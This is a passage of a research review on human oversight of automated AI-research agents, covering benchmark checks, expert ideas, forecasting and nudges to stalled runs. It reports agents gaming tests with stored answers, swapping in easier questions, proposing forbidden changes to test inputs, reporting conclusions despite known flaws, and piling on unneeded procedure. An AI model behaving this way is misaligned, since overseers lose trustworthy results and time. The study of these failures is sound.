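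The check involves reading only 25 examples, so it would not catch a statistical pattern spread across thousands, which is the kind of weakness that agents exploited in the weak-to-strong study. It also does not reveal that a benchmark is too narrow. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT were all part of the validated set, yet agents that optimised for any one of them alone still produced methods that failed elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the check, so its value is plausible but unmeasured. Even so, an hour of reading might stop hundreds of agent-hours from going into a faulty test, so the check doesn't have to succeed often to be worthwhile.

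### AI critics as an alternative

AI judges can also review benchmarks. In AutoBenchmark, they found faults that the solvers' scores could not have revealed. In one version of Rebuttal Bench, files that were supposed to contain neutral evidence gave away the answers. The solvers got nearly everything right, so their scores looked the same as if the subject were too easy. In another case, the agent cited a chapter of a textbook, but the file it had saved was a university home page.

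The agent used the AI judges' criticism to improve its benchmarks. In the undirected run, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, so the scores gave the agent no guidance. The judges failed the first version on all five criteria, the third on two, and the fourth on none. In the Rebuttal Bench run with a detailed specification, they rejected a version that scored 47.4 because it was not feasible. The agent returned to an earlier version and eventually produced one that scored 43.5 and satisfied all five judges. AI judges took part at every level of direction, so the benefit of the detailed specification was in addition to whatever the judges contributed.

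AI reviewers can also find mistakes that people have missed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used leading models to audit two prominent agent benchmarks that people had already reviewed, and found defects in both. Such defects are hard to see because they often come from how the instructions, reference programs, grading scripts and computing environment interact. A model can read all of these together, which a person sampling 25 examples usually won't do. *AutoSciBench* (2026) goes further and concludes that AI can automatically build benchmarks for scientific agents and keep adapting them as the agents improve.

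AI reviewers may accept a well-made test that measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues say that a Graveyard Bench task should hide the refuted idea and ask the solver for ten hypotheses. But their printed example names the idea, giving farming households lockable storage for pesticides, then supplies the trial that tested it and asks whether the trial refutes it. That tests whether a model can read a medical paper, not whether it avoids dead ends. If the AI judges approved this task, they missed a mismatch that a person who knew the benchmark's purpose could have noticed within minutes.

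Another experiment in the same paper shows how far a measure written by AI can differ from expert judgement. Li and colleagues removed a section from well-written research papers and had GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement. They then asked GPT-5.6 to write grading criteria for each missing section, and under those criteria the AI's version beat the human original every time. The criteria listed everything the section might mention, so text that summarised the whole paper scored well, while experts lost marks for leaving things out on purpose.

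Li and colleagues corrected this without asking experts to write better criteria. They took sections from 13 papers as examples of good writing and had a model revise its instructions for producing criteria until the human sections scored higher than the AI's. On papers kept out of the revision, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind the AI's to 2.8 points ahead. The method assumes that the experts' writing is better, but choosing good examples takes much less time than explaining what makes them good. However, the new criteria had the same weakness as a single benchmark. When the team trained a model on one set of criteria, the model's score under a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, on a scale where the human original gets 10.

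For most measures, nobody knows the correct result, so it is hard to say whether a person or an agent has designed the better one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *EvalBuilder* by asking agents to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark with known results. Each agent had 16 hours and could see how seven models had scored on the original. Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the substitute ranked those seven and three new models in the same order as the original.

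The best substitute, built by Claude Opus 4.7, put 69% of pairs in the right order. Five of the ten did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. One substitute built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly ordered 70% of the pairs in which the agent had seen both models, but only 14% of those that included a new one, the kind of overfitting Wen and colleagues warned about. Each percentage comes from at most 45 pairs, and newer models may do better. The experiment shows that these agents were unreliable at designing measures, but it doesn't show how much better an expert would have done in 16 hours, because Zhu and colleagues did not ask any researchers to attempt the same task.

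## Should an expert supply or prune hypotheses?

Once people have settled the problem and the measure, the agents need ideas to test. An expert can add ideas or remove those that look hopeless. Both of Anthropic's studies of automated researchers tested adding ideas, and their results seem to conflict.

### Nine vague hints

In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents on the chat-preference task. Each agent in one team started with a different broad research direction, while the other team's agents started with none. The team with directions improved faster and finished higher, at a PGR of 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, the undirected agents still reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, or a little under 0.7.

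The research team supplied the directions and kept them vague on purpose. It suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another think about reweighting the training data. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the directions or how long it took, but someone who knew the literature could probably write nine like these in under an hour.

Without the hints, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. To track this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment. If a share $p_i$ of the agents is working on family $i$, the entropy in bits is

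$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For eight agents, the entropy is 0 bits if all of them work on self-training, 1 bit if four work on self-training and four on data filtering, and 3 bits if each works on a different family. With six agents on self-training, one on data filtering and one on distillation, it is 1.06 bits, barely more than for an even split between two families. So entropy drops when most agents concentrate on one family, even if a few still work on others. It fell quickly in the undirected team and stayed higher in the directed one.

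The experiment had only one team per condition, and the agents in a team read each other's findings, so it is closer to two data points than to eighteen. It also can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of the hints' content. To separate them, someone would have to give all nine agents the same hint, or nine hints drawn at random.

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. The pool was again skewed towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents committed to them kept using computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else. Wen and colleagues saw both this pattern and the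 harm from prescribed workflows across many development runs, but did not confirm either at full scale. Since Claude wrote the specific ideas, the comparison does not show whether an expert's ideas would have done better.

### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

In the August study, Chen and colleagues tested that with 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures under study. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training objective, data sources and a way to generate the data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every submission. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, trained the target model three times with different random seeds, and scored it the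 same way as the agents' methods.

| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Hours until the agents beat the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 4 | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0.0 |

The average is 6.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 10.9. But every human idea for social bias and reward hacking scored zero, so the agents only had to find something that worked at all. The only human idea for power seeking did not pass the check on general ability. For the other four failures, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. Their eventual lead could be large. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the distance to a perfect score, while the agents' best method closed 67%.

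Much of the gap probably exists because the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts, while each human idea got a single untested one. On social bias, the agents searched for 6.7 hours before any of their methods scored above zero, so untested ideas seem to fail often, whoever proposes them. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

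To test human ideas as starting points, Chen and colleagues launched 30 new runs that each began with one, and compared them with 30 runs on the same failures in which the agents chose their own direction. All five agents in each guided run received the researcher's full write-up, with instructions to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if another approach clearly won after a fair trial. The two sets of runs reached similar scores, though scores vary so much from one failure to another that the pooled comparison could miss a small benefit. The 30 starting ideas included all those that had scored zero, so the similar results suggest that a poor starting idea causes little lasting harm when its score shows that it is poor.

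In the main comparison, all the agents in a guided run shared one idea, unlike the nine agents with nine hints in April. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested, on jailbreaks only, seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea and seven with a different human idea for each of the five agents. The teams' results were statistically indistinguishable throughout the search, though the unguided teams finished slightly ahead. Five different ideas made the search broader at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the search all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits. Chen and colleagues measured entropy over eleven methods at a time, so 0.4 bits corresponds roughly to ten of the eleven belonging to the same family.

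### Why the two studies disagree

The August agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the April agents on Opus 4.6, and a better model may need less guidance. Nobody has tested this by repeating either experiment with the other model. The newer agents also converged on a few families of methods, so if they needed less guidance, it wasn't because they explored more widely. Converging didn't seem to hurt their results, since scores kept rising across all ten failures while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly.

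The August agents also started every run with a survey of published methods, so even unguided agents had much of what a researcher might have told them. Chen and colleagues therefore say their experiment tests only whether a person or the agent should choose the direction, not whether human ideas help. In a trial on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the best score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each condition had only one run. Wen and colleagues gave their agents code for existing methods and some background on training, but describe no comparable survey.

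The most convincing explanation is that the August problems were better studied. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If the literature already contains a good family of methods, little is lost when every agent works on it. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents concentrated on self-training, and the directed team's higher score suggests that other methods were better.

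A human idea may add little when the problem is familiar, as the deception runs show. A researcher spent up to eight hours on the best human idea, but the agents found its core anyway and used it in their winning method. Both approaches trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly.

The jailbreak experiment also counts against the view that variety always helps, although the variety there was short-lived. The form of the advice may affect how long variety lasts. A detailed recipe gets a score, and once another recipe scores higher, every agent can see that and switch. One low score doesn't rule out a hint such as "use interpretability tools", because the agent can always try another idea that fits it. This is speculation, but it would explain why the agents stayed spread out in April but not in August.

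If it is right, the most useful thing an expert can supply is a short list of different directions for problems where the obvious family of methods may not be the best. Such a list costs far less than an idea that takes eight hours, which would cost $1,200 at Chen and colleagues' rates. Software could calculate the entropy during a run and alert someone when it falls.

Even the list of method families might not have to come from an expert. Chen and colleagues had a Claude agent draw one up from the literature, and software could assign one family to each agent, though they did not try this. They tested a filter that let agents train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. With the filter, the winning score was higher on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking. But in the open-ended audit, the winning method found with the filter was much safer on power seeking than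 the one found without it, and worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Forcing novelty can lead to better methods, but not reliably.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Pruning requires predicting how an experiment will turn out, which is a different skill from supplying hypotheses. The weak-to-strong study gives some reason to doubt that experts can predict this well, because the agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Pruning the list beforehand might have removed some of those directions.

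Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and removed the results from the descriptions. Forecasters had to say which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The team recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in natural language processing, with five researchers for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The researchers spent 9.1 minutes on each judgement.

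The majority vote of the five researchers was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than tossing a coin. Taking only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but the team identified those researchers from their answers to the same questions, so the figure is too high. With 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be between about 34% and 63%. These results make it unlikely that a panel would be right three times out of four on questions like these, though experts may still have some foresight.

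Individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to form it. TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals, used agreement as its standard, but these researchers agreed fairly often without showing any measurable accuracy.

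Models could learn to forecast better than this. Off-the-shelf GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with help from an agent that searched older papers, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. On the 45 pairs given to the researchers, the system scored 64.4%, seven pairs more than the researchers' majority vote. The system was also scored more strictly, because it had to judge each pair in both orders and got no credit for inconsistent answers.

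Wen, Si and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons, each between a new idea and an existing baseline. It got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If most of the new ideas failed to beat their baselines, always choosing the baseline would also have scored above 50%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) followed up with *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reaching a similar accuracy with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained an eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. A version that also explained its reasoning scored lower, at 71.4%, but explanations would make it easier for an expert to check a forecast.

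Mule and colleagues' main test is easier in some ways. It leaves out pairs with nearly equal results, and its test ideas come from the same years as the training ideas. It also compares methods from different papers, which Wen, Si and colleagues had avoided because one paper may have used better settings or more data. Both studies rely on published methods, most of which worked well enough for someone to write them up. An agent's raw list of ideas will contain many more failures, and nobody has shown how well either forecaster would do on it.

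### Ratings before and after execution

Experts usually prune by rating ideas, and ratings can mislead even when the raters are careful. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Nobody carrying out or reviewing a project knew whether its idea came from a person or the agent. Each project took 103 hours on average, and four or five experts reviewed the result. Expert reviewers had also rated the ideas before anyone carried them out, so Si and colleagues could compare the two sets of ratings.

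| Mean rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects began, reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, although with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure. An expert who had pruned by the initial ratings would have kept too many of the AI's ideas.

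The ratings were also poor at predicting which ideas from the same source would turn out best. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement ratings of AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended, if anything, to be rated less exciting than the others afterward. Each group had only about twenty ideas, so the true correlation for human ideas could still be moderately positive. Different people also gave the ratings before and after the work, and disagreement between reviewers would weaken any correlation.

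Reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When reviewers saw only the proposals, they often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they saw small gains, missing baselines and high running costs. All the ideas concerned prompting methods, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, so current agents may propose ideas that hold up better. Reviewers would still struggle to judge those ideas in advance, because a written proposal contains no evidence about whether the idea works.

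### When running every idea is cheaper

Suppose an expert has to choose between two ideas. Let *R* be the cost of running one of them, *e* the cost of the expert's judgement, *p* the chance that the expert picks the better idea, and *D* how much more the better idea is worth. Running both costs 2*R* and finds the better one, provided the score is reliable. Asking the expert costs *e* + *R* and loses *D* with probability 1 − *p*. Tossing a coin costs *R* and loses *D* half the time. The expert is therefore the best choice only if

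$$R > e + (1-p)\,D \quad\text{and}\quad \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)D > e$$

Both conditions can hold for some value of *D* only if

$$R > \frac{e}{2p-1}$$

A judgement that takes 9.1 minutes costs about $23 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. If the expert is right 60% of the time, pruning can save money only if an experiment costs more than about $114. The threshold rises to about $228 if the expert is right 55% of the time, and at 50% or below pruning never saves money.

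In the August study, a full run tried roughly 150 methods and cost up to $960 in model fees, or about $6.40 per method. Each method also took half an hour on a GPU. The expert's opinion would have cost several times the model fees for the test, and even a perfect forecaster charging $23 would not have been worth consulting. At that scale, agents should test every idea, with a small pilot first if one depends on a doubtful premise.

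A pilot can also give misleading results. Wen and colleagues note that an idea may fail only because training became unstable. An agent that reads the logs can then fix the settings and try again, while a rule based only on the score would drop the idea. They also found that directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on larger ones. Before a family of methods is dropped, an expert could usefully spend a minute checking whether the test was large enough to show that the methods work.

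The calculation changes for expensive experiments. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project. At that price, it would be worth asking an expert who picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time if that idea were worth between about $230 and $6,600 more than the other. Below that range a coin toss is good enough, and above it running both projects is safer.

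Some alignment failures may appear only after days of work by the model under test, so each experiment would again take a lot of time and compute. For these cases, Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast outcomes, building on the 2025 study. A forecast takes a model very little time or compute, so it could be worth using even at 64% accuracy. Present evidence suggests that an expert's unaided guess is unlikely to be better.

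Experts may be more useful for spotting ideas that can't be run as written. In Si and colleagues' study, one AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another on datasets that lacked the information it needed. Six included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. An expert can find such problems by reading the plan, without predicting the result. Agents that search the web may now catch a missing dataset, but they may still need a person to tell them whether there is money for human evaluation.

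## What can a short message do when a run stalls or drifts?

A run can still go wrong after people have settled the problem, the measure and the first ideas. It stalls when the agent keeps running experiments but the results stop improving, and it drifts when the agent's work no longer serves the original question. A person who notices either can send a message in under a minute. Several projects have published records of such messages. Most of them got a stalled search moving, kept the agent on the original question, or stopped unproductive work.

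### Twenty-two inputs in one day

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) includes a detailed record of an AI agent doing alignment research. Pando tests interpretability tools on 720 small models that each follow a hidden rule, such as outputting yes for a car only if it gets 32 miles per gallon or less. An AI system gets ten of a model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, and has to predict the model's other decisions. The team asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve this predictor. It produced 78 variants in 25.5 hours, for about $600 in API fees, and people sent it 22 inputs.

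| Kind of input | Number | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 6 | Started the session, logged in, configured tools |
| Restarts | 4 | Got the loop going again after context-length interruptions |
| Record-keeping | 3 | Told the agent to log every experiment |
| Permission | 1 | Let the agent edit shared library files |
| Confirmation | 1 | Approved a bug fix the agent had already made |
| Research nudges | 3 | Encouraged bolder ideas, or one particular idea |
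| Clarifying a rule | 1 | Ruled out altering the test inputs |
| Code | 3 | Mainly made the evaluation software five times as fast |

The first five rows are the 15 inputs that Zhong and colleagues class as set-up and process management.

The most useful nudge came after 3 hours and 44 minutes, when the agent had run 21 experiments but had made no notable improvement since the 52-minute mark. A person told it to "try more radical approaches" without suggesting any. In response, the agent wrote a program that built simple candidate rules from the most influential inputs. This program was the first variant to beat the best existing tool on the development models.

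At 10 hours and 30 minutes, someone sent a similar message encouraging "ground-breaking ideas from first principle". The agent spent the next 4.5 hours on techniques such as sparse autoencoders and attention weights, all of which made accuracy worse. At the run's average spending rate, the detour cost about $106. The remaining nudge encouraged the agent to try an idea it had already considered and set aside, and the test showed that the agent had been right to do so.

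The two calls for bolder ideas came after stalls of similar length, so someone watching only the score could not have told the two situations apart. The agent had gone 2 hours and 52 minutes without a notable improvement before the call that worked, and 2 hours and 34 minutes before the one that didn't.

Even after the successful nudge, some of the progress may have come from faster evaluation software. The software came into use from experiment 22, the first after the nudge, so experiments became much quicker just as the plateau ended. The extra speed doesn't explain where the new idea came from, though. Permission to edit library files, one of the "process" inputs, also mattered more than that label suggests. It let the agent add the best existing tool and later rewrite the predictor's main prompt, both of which Zhong and colleagues list among the run's key breakthroughs. As they say, no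 human input pointed the agent to a breakthrough, but people did remove some obstacles.

Accuracy on the 40 models the agent used for development rose from 78.0% to 83.4% over the run. In the final tests, the improvement over the best existing tool was between 0.8 and 2 points, mostly within the margin of error. The agent's quick test, which used four models, was even noisier. The same code scored 83.5% once and 77.3% another time, a wider gap than the run's entire gain. The agent noticed the noise without help and switched to the larger test.

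### Getting a stalled search moving

Comparing guided and unguided copies of the same run should show the effect of a message more clearly than a log does. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that train a language model to do better on a given benchmark. One run used the 30 competition mathematics problems of AIME 2025. When the best score stood at 23.33%, an expert studied the results so far and advised the planning agent on strategy in one copy of the run. That copy reached 26.67% within 1.65 hours, while the unguided copy stayed at 23.33% until the 12-hour limit. Du and colleagues conclude that expert guidance can speed up the research.

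On a 30-question test, these scores correspond to seven and eight correct answers, so the expert's advice may have been worth one extra answer. (Some other AIME scores in the paper, such as 8.89%, are impossible for a single attempt at 30 questions, so the team may have averaged several attempts. With three attempts, the difference would be three answers out of 90.) A model that averages 25% on such questions would typically score about eight percentage points above or below that on any one set of 30, more than twice the reported gain. Du and colleagues ran only one such pair and don't give the wording of the advice, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether guidance helped or what kind to give. Li and colleagues' fork of a benchmark-building run produced a far larger gap, but that was also a single pair.

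Logs of longer projects suggest that changing what an agent is allowed to do can matter more than encouraging it. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), Safdar and Saadeldin followed one agent for ten weeks as it tested about a hundred changes to an image-recognition network, one at a time. Early gains came quickly, but the agent then hit a plateau in which only six of 29 changes helped, together adding about one percentage point of accuracy. It never ran out of ideas, but almost all of them adjusted settings, and it didn't recognise that further adjustments would gain little.

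The team then gave the agent access to research literature, allowed it to change the code, and required it to cite a source for every proposal or state that it had none. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. The next 21 experiments added 1.5 points, about twice as much per experiment as during the plateau. The team made all three changes at once, so the results can't show which mattered most.

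Later, on a harder dataset, the team flagged another plateau and asked the agent to put structural ideas ahead of tuning, without suggesting a specific one. Safdar and Saadeldin give no separate success rate for the period after this message. In the final phase, the team demanded bold structural proposals and listed five example directions. The agent tried versions of all five, but only two of its 18 changes helped, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. The more successful of the two did come from a family on the team's list.

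*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes another run in which a person's permission changed the outcome. The agents studied a fast way to reconstruct gridded maps from incomplete data and received four human inputs over nearly 14 hours. In the first round, they avoided installing extra software and ran the whole study on synthetic data. A person then sent the project back to the idea stage, asked for results of more practical significance, and allowed the agents to install a package for reading real climate records. Six hours later they had a study based on 2,005 monthly maps of sea-surface temperature. The other three inputs were the original brief, a clarification of the page limit and comments on the draft.

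The first round had taken almost eight hours. A line in the original brief permitting new packages might have saved much of that time, although the team may not have foreseen that the agents would avoid them.

### Keeping the question intact

An agent can also keep making progress on the wrong question, often after swapping the required measure for an easier one. A short message can sometimes prevent this. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight trials in which agents developed algorithms for chip-design software. One faculty member and seven students supervised them, and several of the topics were outside the group's expertise.

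Their principle was to "constrain the endpoint, not the route". They specified what would count as success and left the method to the agents. A theory task might require a general construction with a proven guarantee, and an engineering task a working program that beat a fixed baseline. An independent evaluator, which the agents could not rewrite, judged the result. In several trials, the agents could stop only after they had worked for at least eight hours and satisfied the evaluator.

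The supervisors rejected results that answered an easier question, covered only a convenient special case, or repackaged a familiar method. In a project on placement (deciding where each component goes on a chip), the agents proposed restrictions that made a theorem easy to prove but did not match the practical problem, and the supervisors refused them. Rejecting such a proposal takes less expertise than solving the problem, because the person only has to know the goal well enough to see that the answer doesn't meet it.

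Automatic checks don't always catch a substitution. In another trial, an early version of a circuit optimiser passed hundreds of checks by looking up good solutions it had stored for particular inputs. The checks confirmed that the circuits worked but didn't test whether the program was a general optimiser. Trying inputs with no stored solution revealed the problem. In Pando, the agent openly proposed altering the test inputs to see how a model's decisions changed, and one message reminded it that the rules forbade this.

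Sometimes the agent does exactly what people asked, and the request is at fault. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improve large recommendation systems. Engineers realised that the agents' target, a measure of how well a model predicts clicks, gave credit for trivially easy cases where users were going directly to a known destination. They corrected the target while the agents kept running.

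Refusing every change to the question would also be a mistake. In a trial on connecting points on a chip, two groups of agents looked for a fast method that always found the exact optimum, and they had no answer after about 19 and 22 hours. Agents asked for a good approximation found one with a proven guarantee in 4.8 hours. Keeping the original question on placement didn't succeed either, because the complete tool missed its target of a 5% improvement. Zhu, Deng and colleagues allowed questions to change, but only by an explicit decision. A person therefore has to judge whether the easier question is still worth answering, and can't do so if the agent changes the question without saying so.

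To keep agents from giving up, the supervisors told some of them that the final goal was achievable, without knowing whether it was. This is fairly safe when an independent evaluator can reject a false success. In alignment research without such an evaluator, the same message might encourage an agent to present a weak result as the one it was told to find.

### Stopping work that leads nowhere

Excess procedure took up much of the supervisors' attention in the chip-design trials. Agents, and the software that coordinated them, sometimes required another audit or document before the research could continue. Of the 16 interventions that Zhu, Deng and colleagues selected from a project on simplifying logic circuits, four cut back this kind of work. One limited reviews to issues that mattered, and another dropped a rule that required experiments before theory. Because the team chose the 16 interventions,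 one in four is not a reliable estimate of how often such messages are needed.

Software agents can also follow too much procedure. Zhu, Deng and colleagues cite an analysis that blamed this for 114 of 182 cases in which an agent became less efficient. They also cite an experiment in which encouraging GPT-5.2 to write tests increased its output by about 20%, but it still solved 359 of 500 tasks, the same number as before. Discouraging two other models from creating test files cut the text they processed by 33% and 49%, but lowered their success rates by 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points. A standing instruction to test less can therefore save a lot of computing, but it will also remove some useful checks.

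That is a serious drawback in alignment research, where agents already tend to report conclusions despite flaws they have found. Zhu, Deng and colleagues suggest asking whether a check could change the next decision. In the point-connecting trial, a counterexample disproved an early guarantee and the agents found the successful construction 53 minutes later, whereas rechecking a settled result would have changed nothing.

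People also stop lines of research that keep failing. In *MLE Agents*, engineers kept a list of failed directions for the agent to avoid. After the agent had tried tuning the optimiser eight times without success, they added optimiser tuning to the list and pointed the agent towards changes in model architecture. The agent read the new entry at its next iteration, so it never had to wait for a person.

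Eight failures in a row are weaker evidence than they may seem. During the plateau Safdar and Saadeldin report, 21% of changes helped. At that rate, eight changes in a row would all fail about 15% of the time by chance ($0.79^8 \approx 0.15$). Knowing why optimiser tuning is unlikely to help gives an engineer a better reason to block it than the streak alone.

Stopping can save the most when it ends a whole phase of work. Safdar and Saadeldin ended their project after the agent's last six proposals failed, five of which were narrow variations on the same design. They also skipped a longer validation run, which would have taken another week of GPU time to confirm a gain of 0.26 points.

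### Would the run have recovered anyway?

A log can't show what would have happened without a message. People tend to send one after a stretch of poor progress, when some runs are about to recover anyway. They may also be more likely to remember the messages that worked. *Atria Dawn* cites an OpenAI report that over half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, but this doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without intervention.

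*ROAR* (Lin, Ramani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a stalled search recovers, using more than 900 runs of systems that use language models to search for better programs. For three problems, it took runs that had gone N steps without improving and counted how many improved within the next N/3 steps. The share was typically under 15%, and fell to about 4% after long stalls.

By that standard, an improvement soon after a nudge is some evidence that the nudge helped, but weak evidence. If a stalled run has a 15% chance of improving anyway, the chance of at least one improvement by luck after two nudges is $1 - 0.85^2$, or 28%. The rates may also be too low for an agent like the one in Pando, because many of the pooled runs used more rigid search procedures. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent that chose its own next steps on a programming task improved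 its best score on 43% of attempts, compared with 3% for a fixed search using the same model.

Lin and colleagues also found that runs with identical set-ups can end with very different scores. In 12 of the 24 set-ups with enough runs to analyse, the final scores fell into separate clusters. On one packing problem, most runs either failed completely or came close to a perfect score. Two copies of a run could therefore score very differently without any human input, which is another reason to distrust a single fork.

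A convincing test would fork a stalled run many times and send the expert's message to half the copies. If 15% of copies recovered without the message and 50% recovered with it, the test would need about 27 copies per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Pando's average spending rate, running all 54 for two hours each would cost about $2,500 in API fees. A third group could get a generic prompt to try something different, which would show whether the expert's particular words mattered.

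### Could software send the message?

Sending a message takes a minute, but someone has to notice that it is needed. Besides their logged interventions, Safdar and Saadeldin spent one to two hours a day on passive oversight while the project was active. That is 2.5 to 5 minutes per hour of the run, more than the two-minute limit used so far for sparse steering. In Zhu, Deng and colleagues' study, the supervising author later estimated that he had spent only a few active hours a week. Software that monitored runs for stalls could save much of this time.

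The nudge that worked in Pando contained no research advice, so a program could have sent it. Qu and colleagues built a system that automatically prompts the agent, after several rounds without improvement, to reassess its direction and decide whether to continue, revise its strategy or pivot. *HEMO* (2026) more specifically prompts a model to identify overused ideas and propose one substantially different direction, with minor tuning allowed only if it supports that direction. In *AVO* (2026), an agent worked for seven days on fast code for graphics chips, and an automatic supervisor suggested several new directions when it detected a stall. Qu and colleagues' system set records on several tasks, but their main comparisons test the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the prompt.

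The most direct evidence for automatic redirection comes from RSI-Master, which includes an AI reviewer that compares experiments and recommends what to do next. When Du and colleagues removed the reviewer, the average score across seven benchmarks fell from 54.5 to 44.7. That drop is much larger than the difference between the copies with and without expert guidance, which may have been a single mathematics answer. But the reviewer also checks whether claims are justified, so redirection may account for only part of the drop.

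A prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will change course. Near the end of Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small variation on its next turn. They blame much of this on their own rule, which kept a change only if it immediately beat the current best design and so favored small, safe steps. They suggest requiring a new kind of mechanism every few experiments or maintaining several competing designs at once, but have not tested either.

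"Try something radical" can also be the wrong advice. The software in *FML-bench* (2026) steers a stalled agent towards deeper changes if its search has stayed close to the starting point, and back to refining its most recent success if the search has scattered in many directions. After the call for bold ideas failed in Pando, the next listed breakthrough was a modest refinement that combined two tools already in use, so a prompt to refine might have worked better at that point.

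Routine messages are easier to automate. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a managing agent sent only fixed messages to five autonomous projects, such as instructions to resume after a usage limit. All five produced a final paper without research advice from a person. The software in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) alerts the agent when processor use is below 50%, the kind of problem a person spotted in Pando. Software can also decide when to stop if there is a score to track. A rule tested in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) ended two searches early and saved an estimated 66% and 74% of their token costs.

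Automatic review was less helpful when the project needed a different standard. In Chen, Meng and colleagues' second round, AI reviewers twice rejected the proposed hypothesis and sent the agents back to the literature, and later caught two bugs in the experiments. But the first round ran to completion on synthetic data, and a person had to ask for something more significant and permit the software that made it possible. A stall detector could at least prompt the agent to list the permissions that would help it most, which a person could then grant or refuse in a minute.

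## Who should interpret surprising results?

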